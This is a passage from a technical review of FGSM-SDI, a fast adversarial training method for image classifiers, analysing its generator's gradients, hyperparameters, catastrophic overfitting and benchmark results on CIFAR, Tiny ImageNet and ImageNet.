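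In practice, FGSM-SDI alternates single gradient steps on θ and φ rather than solving either the minimisation or the maximisation. What the generator learns depends on the gradient that reaches φ.

### What the generator can learn from

That gradient is sparser than the objective suggests. Let η be the starting point and *r* the signs of the loss gradient at *x* + η. For pixel value *i*, the final perturbation is

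$$\delta_i = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta_i + \alpha\, r_i\big]$$

A small change in the starting point could affect δ in two ways. It shifts the position from which the step begins, and it shifts the place where the attack computes *r*. The second effect contributes nothing to the generator's gradient. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so a tiny change in η almost never changes *r*, and the derivative is zero. Clipping also has zero derivative wherever it is active, because a value beyond the budget ends at the edge whether it overshoots by one level or by seven. What remains is:

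$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \eta_i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x+\delta} & \text{if } |\eta_i+\alpha r_i|<\varepsilon \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } |\eta_i+\alpha r_i|>\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The generator learns from the loss gradient at the finished adversarial example, but only at the pixel values that clipping left alone.

In their later comparison of fast training methods, Jia and colleagues give the step size of FGSM-SDI as α = ε. With this step size, the gradient passes through clipping only if the starting offset and the step have opposite signs, which keeps their sum inside the budget. Otherwise the sum exceeds the budget and clipping blocks the gradient.

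The table follows three pixel values through one attack, with a budget and step of eight brightness levels:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign at the clean image | + | + | − |
| Plain FGSM perturbation | +8 | +8 | −8 |
| Starting offset from the generator | +4 | −2 | −6 |
| Gradient sign at the starting point | + | + | + |
| Offset plus step | +12 | +6 | +2 |
| Final perturbation after clipping | +8 | +6 | +2 |
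| Does the generator receive a gradient? | No | Yes | Yes |

Pixel A ends where plain FGSM would have put it, and any starting offset between 0 and +8 would give the same result. Pixel B ends two levels short of the FGSM value. Pixel C ends on the other side of its original value because its gradient changed sign between the clean image and the starting point.

Suppose the loss gradient at the attacked image is +0.02 for pixel B and −0.01 for pixel C. The generator update then pushes B's offset up from −2 towards 0, which would bring the final perturbation up to +8. It pushes C's offset down from −6 towards −8, which would bring the final perturbation down from +2 to 0. The update doesn't push A's offset in either direction, however large the gradient is there.

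Where the loss is nearly linear, this training rule leads to the same perturbation as FGSM. The gradient has the same signs at the starting point and at the attacked image, so every update reduces the offsets that oppose the step. Once an offset has crossed zero, its gradient becomes zero and the final perturbation is the full +ε or −ε. This perturbation maximizes a linear loss, but FGSM from the unaltered image produces it without a generator.

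A generator can improve the attack where the loss curves. Suppose again that changing a single pixel by *u* levels raises the loss by 8*u* − *u*², which peaks at *u* = 4. The slope at a start of −2 is positive, so the eight-level step lands on 6, past the peak. The slope at 6 is negative and clipping isn't active, so the generator's update lowers the start. Repeated updates bring the start to −4, and the step then lands on the peak.

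Other starts do not lead to the peak. From +2, the step would land on 10, and clipping brings it back to 8, where the loss is no higher than on the unaltered image. The slope of the loss at 8 is strongly negative, but clipping stops the gradient from reaching the generator. From +6, the step lands on −2, and the update raises the start towards 8, which moves the landing point only as far as 0. In this example, the generator finds the peak only if its start already opposes the step.

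Real generators are less likely to get stuck so completely, because the same convolution filters produce the offsets for every pixel of every image. An update driven by some pixels also changes the offsets of the others, and can bring a blocked pixel back inside the budget. A main argument for learned starts is that they put the gradient computation in a more useful part of the loss surface, but the training gradient contains no information about that. If the generator's starts have this benefit, it is a by-product of learning where the step should land.

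The step size α determines how many pixel values contribute. If the offsets were uniformly random, as in FGSM-RS, half of the values would contribute with α = ε, 37.5% with α = 1.25ε, and none with α = 2ε, so at 2ε the generator couldn't learn at all. A step of ε/2 would raise the share to 75%, but it would be too small to cancel every bad offset.

A trained generator's offsets aren't uniformly random, so the share of entries in δ that pass gradient back to the generator has to be measured. This is easy to do by counting the entries that lie strictly between −ε and +ε. If the share falls close to zero during training, further generator updates do almost nothing. The function that keeps the generator's output between −1 and 1 can also weaken the gradient. A hard limit blocks the gradient completely wherever the raw output is outside that range, while tanh only shrinks it, for example to 44%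 where the tanh output is −0.75.

All of this follows from the published equations, and an implementation may differ from them. For example, it may also clip the attacked image to valid pixel values, which would block the gradient at very dark and very bright pixels. Or it may pass gradients through the clipping step unchanged, so every pixel value would contribute. Jia and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who builds on it should check which operations lie between the loss and the generator's weights.

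### How often to update the generator

The interval *k* is the one new setting that FGSM-SDI adds to fast adversarial training. Jia and colleagues tried six values with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Interval *k* | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.05 | 52.95 | 51.16 | 49.80 | 47.06 |
| 2 | 85.14 | 52.63 | 50.90 | 49.75 | 47.36 |
| 10 | 84.80 | 53.33 | 51.79 | 50.47 | 47.99 |
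| 20 | 84.86 | 53.73 | 52.18 | 51.00 | 48.52 |
| 30 | 84.45 | 53.30 | 51.77 | 50.09 | 47.03 |
| 40 | 84.73 | 52.96 | 51.34 | 49.62 | 47.24 |

Robust accuracy rises as *k* goes from 1 to 20, apart from a small dip at *k* = 2 under PGD and CW, and then falls slightly. The method uses *k* = 20, which also saves training time. With batches of 128 images, CIFAR-10 has 391 batches per epoch, so a 110-epoch run updates the classifier about 43,000 times. At *k* = 20, the generator gets only about 2,150 updates, or roughly 20 per epoch.

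Jia and colleagues call it surprising that a generator with a twentieth of the training produces a more robust classifier, and they do not explain why. Part of the effect may be chance. The results under AutoAttack span only 1.5 points, and an accuracy of about 48% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point, before counting the variation between training runs. The drop from *k* = 20 to *k* = 30 is also about as large as the rise from *k* = 1 to *k* = 20, which looks more like noise than a smooth optimum. The row for *k* = 20 matches the method's best-checkpoint result in the main comparison almost exactly, so Jia and colleagues seem to have chosen *k* on the same test images that they used for the final score, which slightly favours the winning value.

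The safer reading is that *k* has little effect on robustness between 1 and 40. A plausible reason, which no experiment has isolated, is that the generator receives gradient signs from the current classifier with every batch, so its starting points keep responding to the classifier even when its own weights are not updated. Wang and Yu's image-only generator lacked this input and was updated five times per batch, a hundred times as often as FGSM-SDI's generator at *k* = 20.

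If the advantage of *k* = 20 over *k* = 1 is real, more varied perturbations could explain it. Generator updates tend to remove offsets that oppose the step, and each removal turns an intermediate perturbation into a full +ε or −ε. With *k* = 20 the generator gets fewer updates, so it might keep more of the intermediate values. Jia and colleagues also credit variety when they explain how their method differs from two-step PGD training, whose first step gives every pixel value an offset of fixed size. When two-step PGD starts from zero and uses steps of ε/2, the perturbation of a pixel value is +ε or −ε if the two steps agree and 0 if they don't, whereas the generator's offsets can take any size. This explanation for the effect of *k* is a conjecture. Comparing the share of perturbations at ±ε for *k* = 1 and *k* = 20 would test it.

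In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues varied *m*, the number of steps the generator takes per update, and tracked the classifier's PGD-10 accuracy on test images during training. More steps gave higher accuracy, especially early in the run. They conclude that the classifier becomes more robust as the generator's training progresses, which seems at first to conflict with the previous experiment.

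The two results are compatible because *k* and *m* change different things. Lowering *k* makes the generator and classifier update almost together. Raising *m* gives the generator several consecutive steps against a fixed classifier, so each step still applies to the network it was computed for. The early advantage also makes sense, because the generator begins with random weights and its offsets bear little relation to the attack step. About half of them should therefore oppose the step and pass a gradient. The generator can learn the most from extra steps at this stage, and they shorten the period in which the classifier trains on poor starting points. Later, fewer offsets may oppose the attack step, which would make the extra steps less effective. The *m* experiment used only PGD-10, a fairly weak test, so it doesn't show whether a higher *m* would improve the finished classifier under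 AutoAttack.

### Settings to copy

Jia and colleagues train the classifier by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a standard optimiser that combines each batch's gradient with those of earlier batches. They also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update.

| Setting | Main schedule | Short cyclic schedule | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
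| Epochs | 110 | 30 | 90 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 105 | Cyclic, with a maximum of 0.2 | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 30 and 60 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Budget (brightness levels) | 8 | 8 | 2, 4 or 8 |

The main schedule uses a batch size of 128, according to Jia and colleagues' later comparison. The schedule and batch size, together with α = ε and *k* = 20, are all of the classifier's settings. The learning rate stays at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs and is lower only for the last ten. This late cut limits the time for robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues saw begin shortly after the first cut in their runs.

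Jia and colleagues write the generator's update as plain gradient ascent and give neither an optimiser nor a learning rate for it. The generator could learn very slowly with the classifier's optimiser and learning rate, which are the obvious defaults. Its output is multiplied by ε, which scales its gradient by the same factor, about 0.03 for a budget of 8/255. Clipping then removes a large part of the remaining gradient.

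The closest published recipe comes from L2L, the learned optimiser whose two-step version resembles FGSM-SDI. Jiang and colleagues trained both networks for 100 epochs. For the classifier, they used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0002 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 30, 60 and 90. For the generator, they used Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and the same weight decay. They chose Adam to balance the progress of the two networks automatically.

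Adam largely solves the scale problem, because multiplying all gradients by 0.03 hardly changes its steps. Its drawback for FGSM-SDI is that when clipping blocks the gradient through nearly all pixel values, Adam enlarges the small, noisy gradient from the remaining few into steps of ordinary size. Plain gradient ascent would take smaller steps. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 is a reasonable first choice for FGSM-SDI, but the best learning rate for L2L may be different because its generator produces the whole perturbation without a signed step.

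### Why joint training can be unstable

In ordinary training, a small enough step lowers the loss. When one network is trained to raise a loss and another to lower it, each network's step changes the other's objective, and small steps no longer guarantee that training will converge.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with one number for each network. Let *a* stand for the classifier and *b* for the attack, and let the loss be their product:

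$$\min_{a}\;\max_{b}\; ab$$

The stable solution is *a* = *b* = 0. Each step changes *a* in proportion to −*b* and *b* in proportion to *a*. The combined movement is always at right angles to the line from (*a*, *b*) to the solution, so the point circles the solution without approaching it. Starting from (1, 0) with steps of 0.0001, it follows the circle *a*² + *b*² = 1 almost exactly.

If both numbers move at once, larger steps take them away from the solution faster. With a step size of *h*, each update multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + *h*². At *h* = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 updates. Alternating updates, in which *b* moves first and *a* then moves based on *b*'s new value, keep the distance bounded for any step size below 2, but the two numbers still don't converge. FGSM-SDI alternates in this way, since the classifier trains on an attack from the updated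 generator.

The example shows what can go wrong but not how often, because a neural network's loss is far more complicated than a product of two numbers. Jiang and colleagues connect the example to adversarial training through the quality of the attack. If the attack is far from the worst case, the classifier's update on the attacked image can work against the update that the worst perturbation would produce. Training then lowers the classifier's loss on weak attacks while making it more vulnerable to strong ones.

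As a further precaution, L2L uses a two-time-scale rule from GAN training, under which the two networks learn at different speeds. If one network learns much faster, it can stay close to its best response to the other, which gives the slower network a more predictable opponent. The balance of speeds in L2L also shifts during training. By the last ten epochs, the classifier's learning rate has fallen by a factor of 1,000, while the generator's hasn't changed. In FGSM-SDI, by contrast, the generator learns more slowly than the classifier because it updates on only one of every 20 batches.

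Such a slow generator probably works in large part because of the corrective FGSM step, which L2L lacks. The generator's gradient also disappears wherever its offsets agree with the step, which may dampen the circling by making the generator change less. When Jia and colleagues trained FGSM-SDI several times on CIFAR-10, its PGD-10 accuracy on test images followed a stable course across the runs.

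## Checking whether the generator prevents catastrophic overfitting

FGSM-SDI never collapsed in the published experiments when its generator received the gradient. Jia and colleagues, who developed the method, ran all of those experiments. Their control runs suggest that the second attack gradient prevents the collapse, with or without a generator.

### Detecting the collapse during training

The basic check is to measure accuracy under a multi-step attack on images held out from training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, sets aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and runs PGD-10 on them after every epoch. Pan defines a run as collapsed if this accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%.

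An alarm has to go off sooner than that. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, Pan's PGD-10 accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below. Pan therefore set the alarm at 8 points and restored an average of earlier weights when it went off. One run recovered this way and finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the threshold at 10 points, the alarm went off an epoch later and the same run finished at 7.94%. These thresholds come from a single training method, so users of FGSM-SDI would have to calibrate their own. The check would add about 7% to FGSM-SDI's classifier passes, since it computes ten attack gradients for each of 1,000 images and FGSM-SDI needs three passes for every training image.

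Attacks with too few steps can hide a collapse. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the classifier. PGD-10 can also miss a collapse. The image-only version of FGSM-SDI lost all its accuracy under AutoAttack but kept enough under PGD-10 that Pan's definition would not count it as collapsed. Another of Pan's runs ended with 59.2% accuracy on the held-out images under PGD-10, but accuracy on test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the classifier had memorised the validation distribution, which is puzzling because it never trained on those images. The finished classifier should be tested with AutoAttack on separate images, whatever the training curves look like.

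The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy can exceed 80 points after a collapse, which makes it good for confirming one. It is a poor predictor of collapse, since Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs. A clearer sign is FGSM accuracy jumping up while PGD accuracy falls.

Another signal is the success rate of the training attacks, the share of attacked training images that the classifier gets wrong. Measuring it takes no extra computation, because the weight update already produces the predictions. Jia and colleagues tracked it for several methods on CIFAR-10. FGSM-RS, two-step PGD training and FGSM-SDI had similar success rates until about epoch 70. The rate for FGSM-RS then dropped sharply, while the other two methods' attacks kept working.

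A falling attack success rate is ambiguous, because it can also mean that the classifier is becoming more robust. Comparing accuracy on attacked and unaltered images helps to tell the two cases apart. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that collapsed classifiers were at least as accurate on attacked training images as on unaltered ones, which means the attack had stopped working. FGSM-SDI can make this comparison on every batch because it already runs the unaltered images through the classifier to get the generator's input.

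Gradients give the earliest warning of catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, the cosine between the loss gradient at the attack's starting point and the gradient at the finished adversarial example. Training already computes the first gradient, and the second takes almost no extra computation if the backward pass for the weight update continues to the pixels. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan tracked a related quantity, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Robustness fell only after that, within 75 batches. A check that runs once per epoch will usually miss this warning.

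### The results for FGSM-SDI

On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS lost all its robustness to PGD-10 soon after epoch 70 of 110. FGSM-SDI ended the same schedule with 52.81% accuracy on test images and 64.14% on training images. Jia and colleagues found the same contrast on three other datasets:

| Data | Classifier | Budget (brightness levels) | FGSM-RS, PGD-50 (%) | FGSM-SDI, PGD-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
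| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 0.02 | 51.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 0.19 | 30.08 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreActResNet-18 | 8 | 0.00 | 19.16 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2 | 48.67 | 49.35 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4 | 32.66 | 36.63 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 8 | 0.00 | 21.61 |

The first three rows give results for the last checkpoint. They hold up under AutoAttack, where accuracy is 0.00% for FGSM-RS on all three datasets and between 14% and 48% for FGSM-SDI. The ImageNet rows are weaker evidence because they have no AutoAttack results. In those rows, the random start works almost as well as the learned one when the perturbation limit is two brightness levels, but the random start fails completely when the limit is eight.

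The small number of runs limits how much these results can prove. Collapses are partly random, and one of Pan's training methods collapsed in two runs out of four. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, it takes 29 runs without a collapse to bring that limit below 10%. Jia and colleagues' repeated CIFAR-10 runs were stable, but Jia and colleagues don't estimate how often FGSM-SDI might fail.

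### Generator or extra gradient?

Jia and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the training attacks. In their account, a better starting point keeps the attacks effective, and training on them keeps the loss close to linear around each image.

Their evidence for the first point is the success rate, which fell for FGSM-RS at the time of the collapse but not for FGSM-SDI. But resistance to the training attack is part of what defines catastrophic overfitting, so the drop could just as well be a symptom as a cause. For the second point, they plotted the loss along an adversarial direction and a random one. The surface for FGSM-SDI was closer to linear in the adversarial direction than those for FGSM-RS and two other fast methods. These plots are only a qualitative comparison, and the average cosine between gradients over the whole test set would be stronger evidence.

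The control runs are more informative. All of those in the table use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the 110-epoch schedule:

| Training method | Attack gradients per image | Trained generator? | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 1 | No | Yes |
| FGSM-SDI, image-only generator | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Two-step PGD training | 2 | No | No |
| FGSM-SDI, generator receives only the signed gradient | 2 | Yes | No |
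| FGSM-SDI, full version | 2 | Yes | No |

Both methods with one attack gradient collapsed, and all three with two gradients stayed robust, whether or not they used a generator. The simplest explanation is that the second gradient prevents the collapse at this budget and that the generator raises accuracy, since two-step PGD training, which has no generator, ends about four points lower under AutoAttack.

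The generator could still matter for stability where two gradients alone are not enough, for example at a larger budget. The table also lacks a useful control, FGSM-SDI with the generator frozen at its random initial weights. That version would still use two gradients and produce varied, image-dependent starts. If it also stayed robust, preventing the collapse would not require training the generator.

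Jia and colleagues also credit the variety of the generator's starting points. Teymourian and colleagues stress variety too. In their account, which they call epsilon overfitting, the classifier fits perturbations of one fixed size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that training can succeed without this kind of variety. They modified PGD-10 training so that every pixel value in the final perturbation was either +ε or −ε. The classifiers averaged 50.64% robust accuracy over five runs, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Plain FGSM, which also uses only extreme values, ended at 0.00%. The modified PGD-10 training succeeded because its attack found the right extreme values, which required several gradients. Variety may still help an attack that uses only one gradient.

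Whether FGSM-RS collapses also depends on the training schedule. In Jia and colleagues' runs with a 30-epoch schedule and a cyclic learning rate, it did not collapse, and its best and last checkpoints both had 42.92% accuracy under AutoAttack. They credit the cyclic learning rate, but these runs were also much shorter than the 70 epochs that FGSM-RS trained for before collapsing on the long schedule. Someone who plans to train for only 30 epochs at 8/255 may have no collapse to prevent, and would then need to justify the generator by its gain in accuracy.

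### Rival explanations of the collapse

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. In *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) called it poorly understood and offered an explanation based on a taxonomy of adversarial examples. Their remedy changes the learning objective, the loss function and the starting point together, so it is hard to tell from its success how much the starting point alone matters. Four other explanations have more specific implications for a learned starting point.

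Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute catastrophic overfitting to strong curvature of the loss within the perturbation budget. They observed it even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. A single filter was enough to make that network non-linear near an image.

They explain the random start in the same terms. For a uniform start and a step α between 0 and 2ε, the mean squared length of the perturbation over *d* pixel values is

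$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

With α = 1.25ε and a budget of 8/255, FGSM-RS typically changes each pixel value by about 7/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 was about as robust as FGSM-RS. But FGSM-RS still collapsed in Jia and colleagues' long runs, so shorter perturbations do not always prevent collapse.

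The strongest support for the account comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who added a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps the gradient at each image aligned with the gradient at a random nearby point. It prevented the collapse in their experiments, even at large perturbation budgets. But when Zhao and colleagues used GradAlign at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, training collapsed in all three runs. Whether the penalty works seems to depend on the training settings, or else it doesn't control all the non-linearity that matters.

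**Forgotten cross-class features.** *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the loss of robustness to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It measures this sharing by calculating how much each internal feature contributes to each class's score on adversarial examples, then summing the positive cosine similarities between the contributions for every pair of classes. In ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, the sum fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last. In a fast training run that collapsed, it fell to 2.1.

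That run is the paper's only experiment on catastrophic overfitting, and it shows just a correlation. The similarity score is calculated from adversarial examples, so it might fall because the classifier has stopped recognising them. In the proposed mechanism, training gradually drops shared features because they raise the scores of wrong classes and so keep the loss from falling further. This fits a slow decline over many epochs better than a collapse within one, and it doesn't explain why the number of attack steps matters so much.

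Zhao and colleagues propose that catastrophic overfitting resembles a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training images and the classifier learns to respond to it instead of to the image's content. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class. The classifier then identifies the correct class from the perturbation, which would explain its high accuracy under FGSM and its failure under other attacks.

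To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a loss term that pushes new perturbations away from their class average. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the term raised the final accuracy of FGSM-RS under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76%. As written, the term should have no effect, because it depends on the classifier's weights only through the sign function, which passes no gradient back, so the implementation presumably uses a smoother function. A term that acts on the input gradient could also make the loss more linear, so the test doesn't clearly separate the trigger account from the first one.

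Zhao and colleagues also borrowed a repair method from research on backdoors. When a classifier collapsed, they trained it on unaltered images for one epoch and then resumed fast training. All three FGSM-RS runs ended stable, with about 15% accuracy under AutoAttack, although they warn that the collapse tends to return. They also found that collapsed classifiers had some weights unusually far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in three out of three runs, whereas ordinary weight regularisation did not.

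In their experiments, FGSM-MEP, a prior-guided method similar to the learned start, collapsed in all three CIFAR-10 runs at 16/255. An informed start can therefore fail at a large perturbation budget, at least when its information comes from earlier versions of the classifier. FGSM-SDI uses a gradient from the current classifier, so it might do better.

**Weight drift.** During plain FGSM training, Pan saved the current weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

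Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value along the path. After the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% along the same path. The training loss therefore barely changes when robustness is lost, so minimizing it does almost nothing to restore robustness.

This experiment gives a better explanation of why training doesn't recover than of why the weights leave the robust region. Resetting the weights to their average is also a limited remedy. It prevented collapses in four runs of a method that Pan designed for this purpose, but it didn't fix plain FGSM training, where Pan had measured the drift. The average also drifts in plain FGSM training, and the best result there under AutoAttack was 38.34%.

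The four accounts are partly compatible, since they describe the loss surface, the features, the perturbations and the weights of the same failing classifier. None of their experiments includes FGSM-SDI, but each account implies a condition under which a learned start should help, and each condition is measurable:

| Account | A learned start should help if | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Local non-linearity | It keeps the loss nearly linear within the budget | Track the cosine between the gradients at the image and at the starting point, which FGSM-SDI already computes |
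| Cross-class features | Its attacks preserve features that classes share | Compare the similarity score at the last checkpoint with that of PGD training |
| Backdoor-like trigger | Its perturbations don't reveal the class through a simple pattern | Train a small classifier to predict the label from the perturbation alone |
| Weight drift | Its attacks raise the training loss when robustness falls | Calculate FGSM-SDI's loss along a path from healthy to collapsed FGSM-RS weights |

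The last test would be especially useful with two-step PGD as a comparison. If both attacks raised the loss equally along the path, the second gradient would account for the protection. If the loss rose more steeply for FGSM-SDI, that would show that the generator adds protection of its own. FGSM-SDI could do badly on the trigger test, because one small network produces the starting points for all images and receives gradients that depend on the correct label. The network might learn a regular, class-specific pattern that a classifier can exploit.

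### Robust overfitting remains

Robust overfitting, a slower decline in robust accuracy, still occurs when the collapse is prevented. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-SDI's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 17.00% at the best checkpoint to 14.10% at the last, while its clean accuracy rose slightly. AutoAttack accuracy fell by a similar amount with PGD-10 training, from 16.00% to 12.84%. Since training with a ten-step attack doesn't prevent this decline, a better starting point for a single-step attack is unlikely to prevent it.

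On CIFAR-10 the decline is only about 0.6 points, but the gap between training and test accuracy is still large. At the end of training, the gap under PGD-10 was 11.3 points for FGSM-SDI and 10.4 points for PGD-10 training. Plotting PGD-10 accuracy on both training and test images shows which kind of overfitting has occurred, because catastrophic overfitting makes both curves collapse.

Larger perturbation budgets make catastrophic overfitting more likely, but above 8/255 they can reduce robust overfitting. In the cross-class study's PGD training, robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points between the best and last checkpoints at 8/255, and by 3.2 points at 16/255. Users of FGSM-SDI still need to save the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images.

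### Conditions that still need testing

The most important gap is the lack of tests at larger perturbation budgets on CIFAR. Jia and colleagues tested FGSM-SDI on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only at 8/255, and there appears to be no later test above that. Methods that need less compute begin to fail at these larger budgets. FGSM-RS collapsed at 10/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, and *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) puts the limit for FGSM-RS at about 11/255. At 16/255, a smaller step can keep FGSM-RS from collapsing, but its robustness is then low.

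Existing results provide targets for FGSM-SDI at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, and found 22.24% for FGSM-RS with early stopping and 30.65% for PGD-10 training. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) caution that perturbations this large can change the true class of some images, so it would be sensible to test 12/255 too.

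It is also unclear whether the generator prevents catastrophic overfitting or only postpones it. FGSM-RS trained normally for about 70 epochs before it failed, and the published FGSM-SDI runs stop at 110. Rice and colleagues likewise saw a random-start method collapse only when they trained it to convergence. Training FGSM-SDI for 200 epochs would show which it does.

The step size needs testing too. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) found in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that a variant of FGSM-RS collapsed at ε = 8/255 once the step reached 1.5ε. FGSM-SDI usually uses a shorter step of ε, and its behaviour with longer steps is unknown.

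Jia and colleagues tested their generator method, FGSM-SDI, only on convolutional classifiers and everyday photographs. Teymourian and colleagues tested other fast methods on medical images and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On PathMNIST, a medical dataset, their own method reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER, which do well on standard benchmarks, had less than 2%. Neither their comparison nor Pan's table of 19 published fast methods includes FGSM-SDI. A new test of FGSM-SDI should include two-step PGD training with the same data, budget and schedule. If the PGD training collapsed and FGSM-SDI didn't, that would be the first direct evidence that the generator itself prevents catastrophic overfitting.

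## Measuring how much robustness the generator adds

On CIFAR-10, a model trained with FGSM-SDI has about four percentage points higher accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training than one trained with two-step PGD, which computes the same number of attack gradients without a generator. This is the best available estimate of what the generator adds, but it comes from a single comparison in which the two attacks probably also used different step sizes, and no independent group appears to have repeated it.

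### Results on four datasets

Jia and colleagues published their results in 2022. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger ones. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean images, under PGD-50 and under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Data, classifier and budget in brightness levels | FGSM-RS | FGSM-SDI | PGD-10 training |
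|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8 | 73.81 / 41.26 / 37.07 | 84.86 / 52.18 / 48.50 | 82.32 / 52.60 / 48.68 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, 8 | 74.29 / 39.98 / 36.40 | 86.40 / 54.60 / 51.17 | 85.17 / 54.87 / 51.67 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 8 | 49.85 / 21.82 / 18.29 | 60.67 / 30.60 / 25.23 | 57.52 / 28.87 / 25.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18, 8 | 44.98 / 17.36 / 14.08 | 46.46 / 22.76 / 17.00 | 43.60 / 19.86 / 16.00 |
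| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 2 | 67.65 / 48.67 / – | 66.01 / 49.35 / – | 64.81 / 47.98 / – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4 | 63.65 / 32.66 / – | 59.62 / 36.63 / – | 59.19 / 35.41 / – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 8 | 53.89 / 0.00 / – | 48.51 / 21.61 / – | 49.52 / 21.17 / – |

The CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet rows show results from the best checkpoint, because FGSM-RS with ResNet-18 has no robustness left at the last checkpoint. The ImageNet rows probably show results from the end of training, since a best checkpoint would be unlikely to score 0.00%.

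FGSM-SDI comes close to the robustness of PGD-10 training on every dataset and takes about a third of the time to train. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it is 0.2 points behind under AutoAttack and 2.5 points ahead on clean images. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger WRN-34-10 improves AutoAttack accuracy by similar amounts for both methods, 2.7 points for FGSM-SDI and 3.0 for PGD-10 training.

PGD-50 overstates FGSM-SDI's robustness relative to PGD-10 training on the datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-SDI leads by 1.7 points under PGD-50 but trails by 0.3 under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, its lead shrinks from 2.9 points under PGD-50 to 1.0 under AutoAttack. The likely reason is the loss the attacks use. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-SDI keeps its 1.7-point lead under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so a badly chosen step size can't explain the difference. But under CW, which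 replaces the cross-entropy loss, FGSM-SDI trails by 1.7 points.

The ImageNet results need the same caution, because they include neither CW nor AutoAttack. At a budget of eight levels, FGSM-SDI's accuracy falls from 26.64% under PGD-10 to 21.61% under PGD-50, and a stronger attack would probably lower it further. At four levels, FGSM-SDI is 4.0 points more accurate than FGSM-RS under PGD-50 but 4.0 points less accurate on clean images, so which method is better at that budget depends on how important robustness is relative to clean accuracy.

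### How the gain depends on the comparison

The next table compares FGSM-SDI with several other ways of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies at the last checkpoint.

| Compared with | Epochs | Other method (%) | FGSM-SDI (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, collapsed | 110 | 0.00 | 47.91 | +47.91 |
| Random start at ±ε/2, step of ε | 110 | 42.37 | 47.91 | +5.54 |
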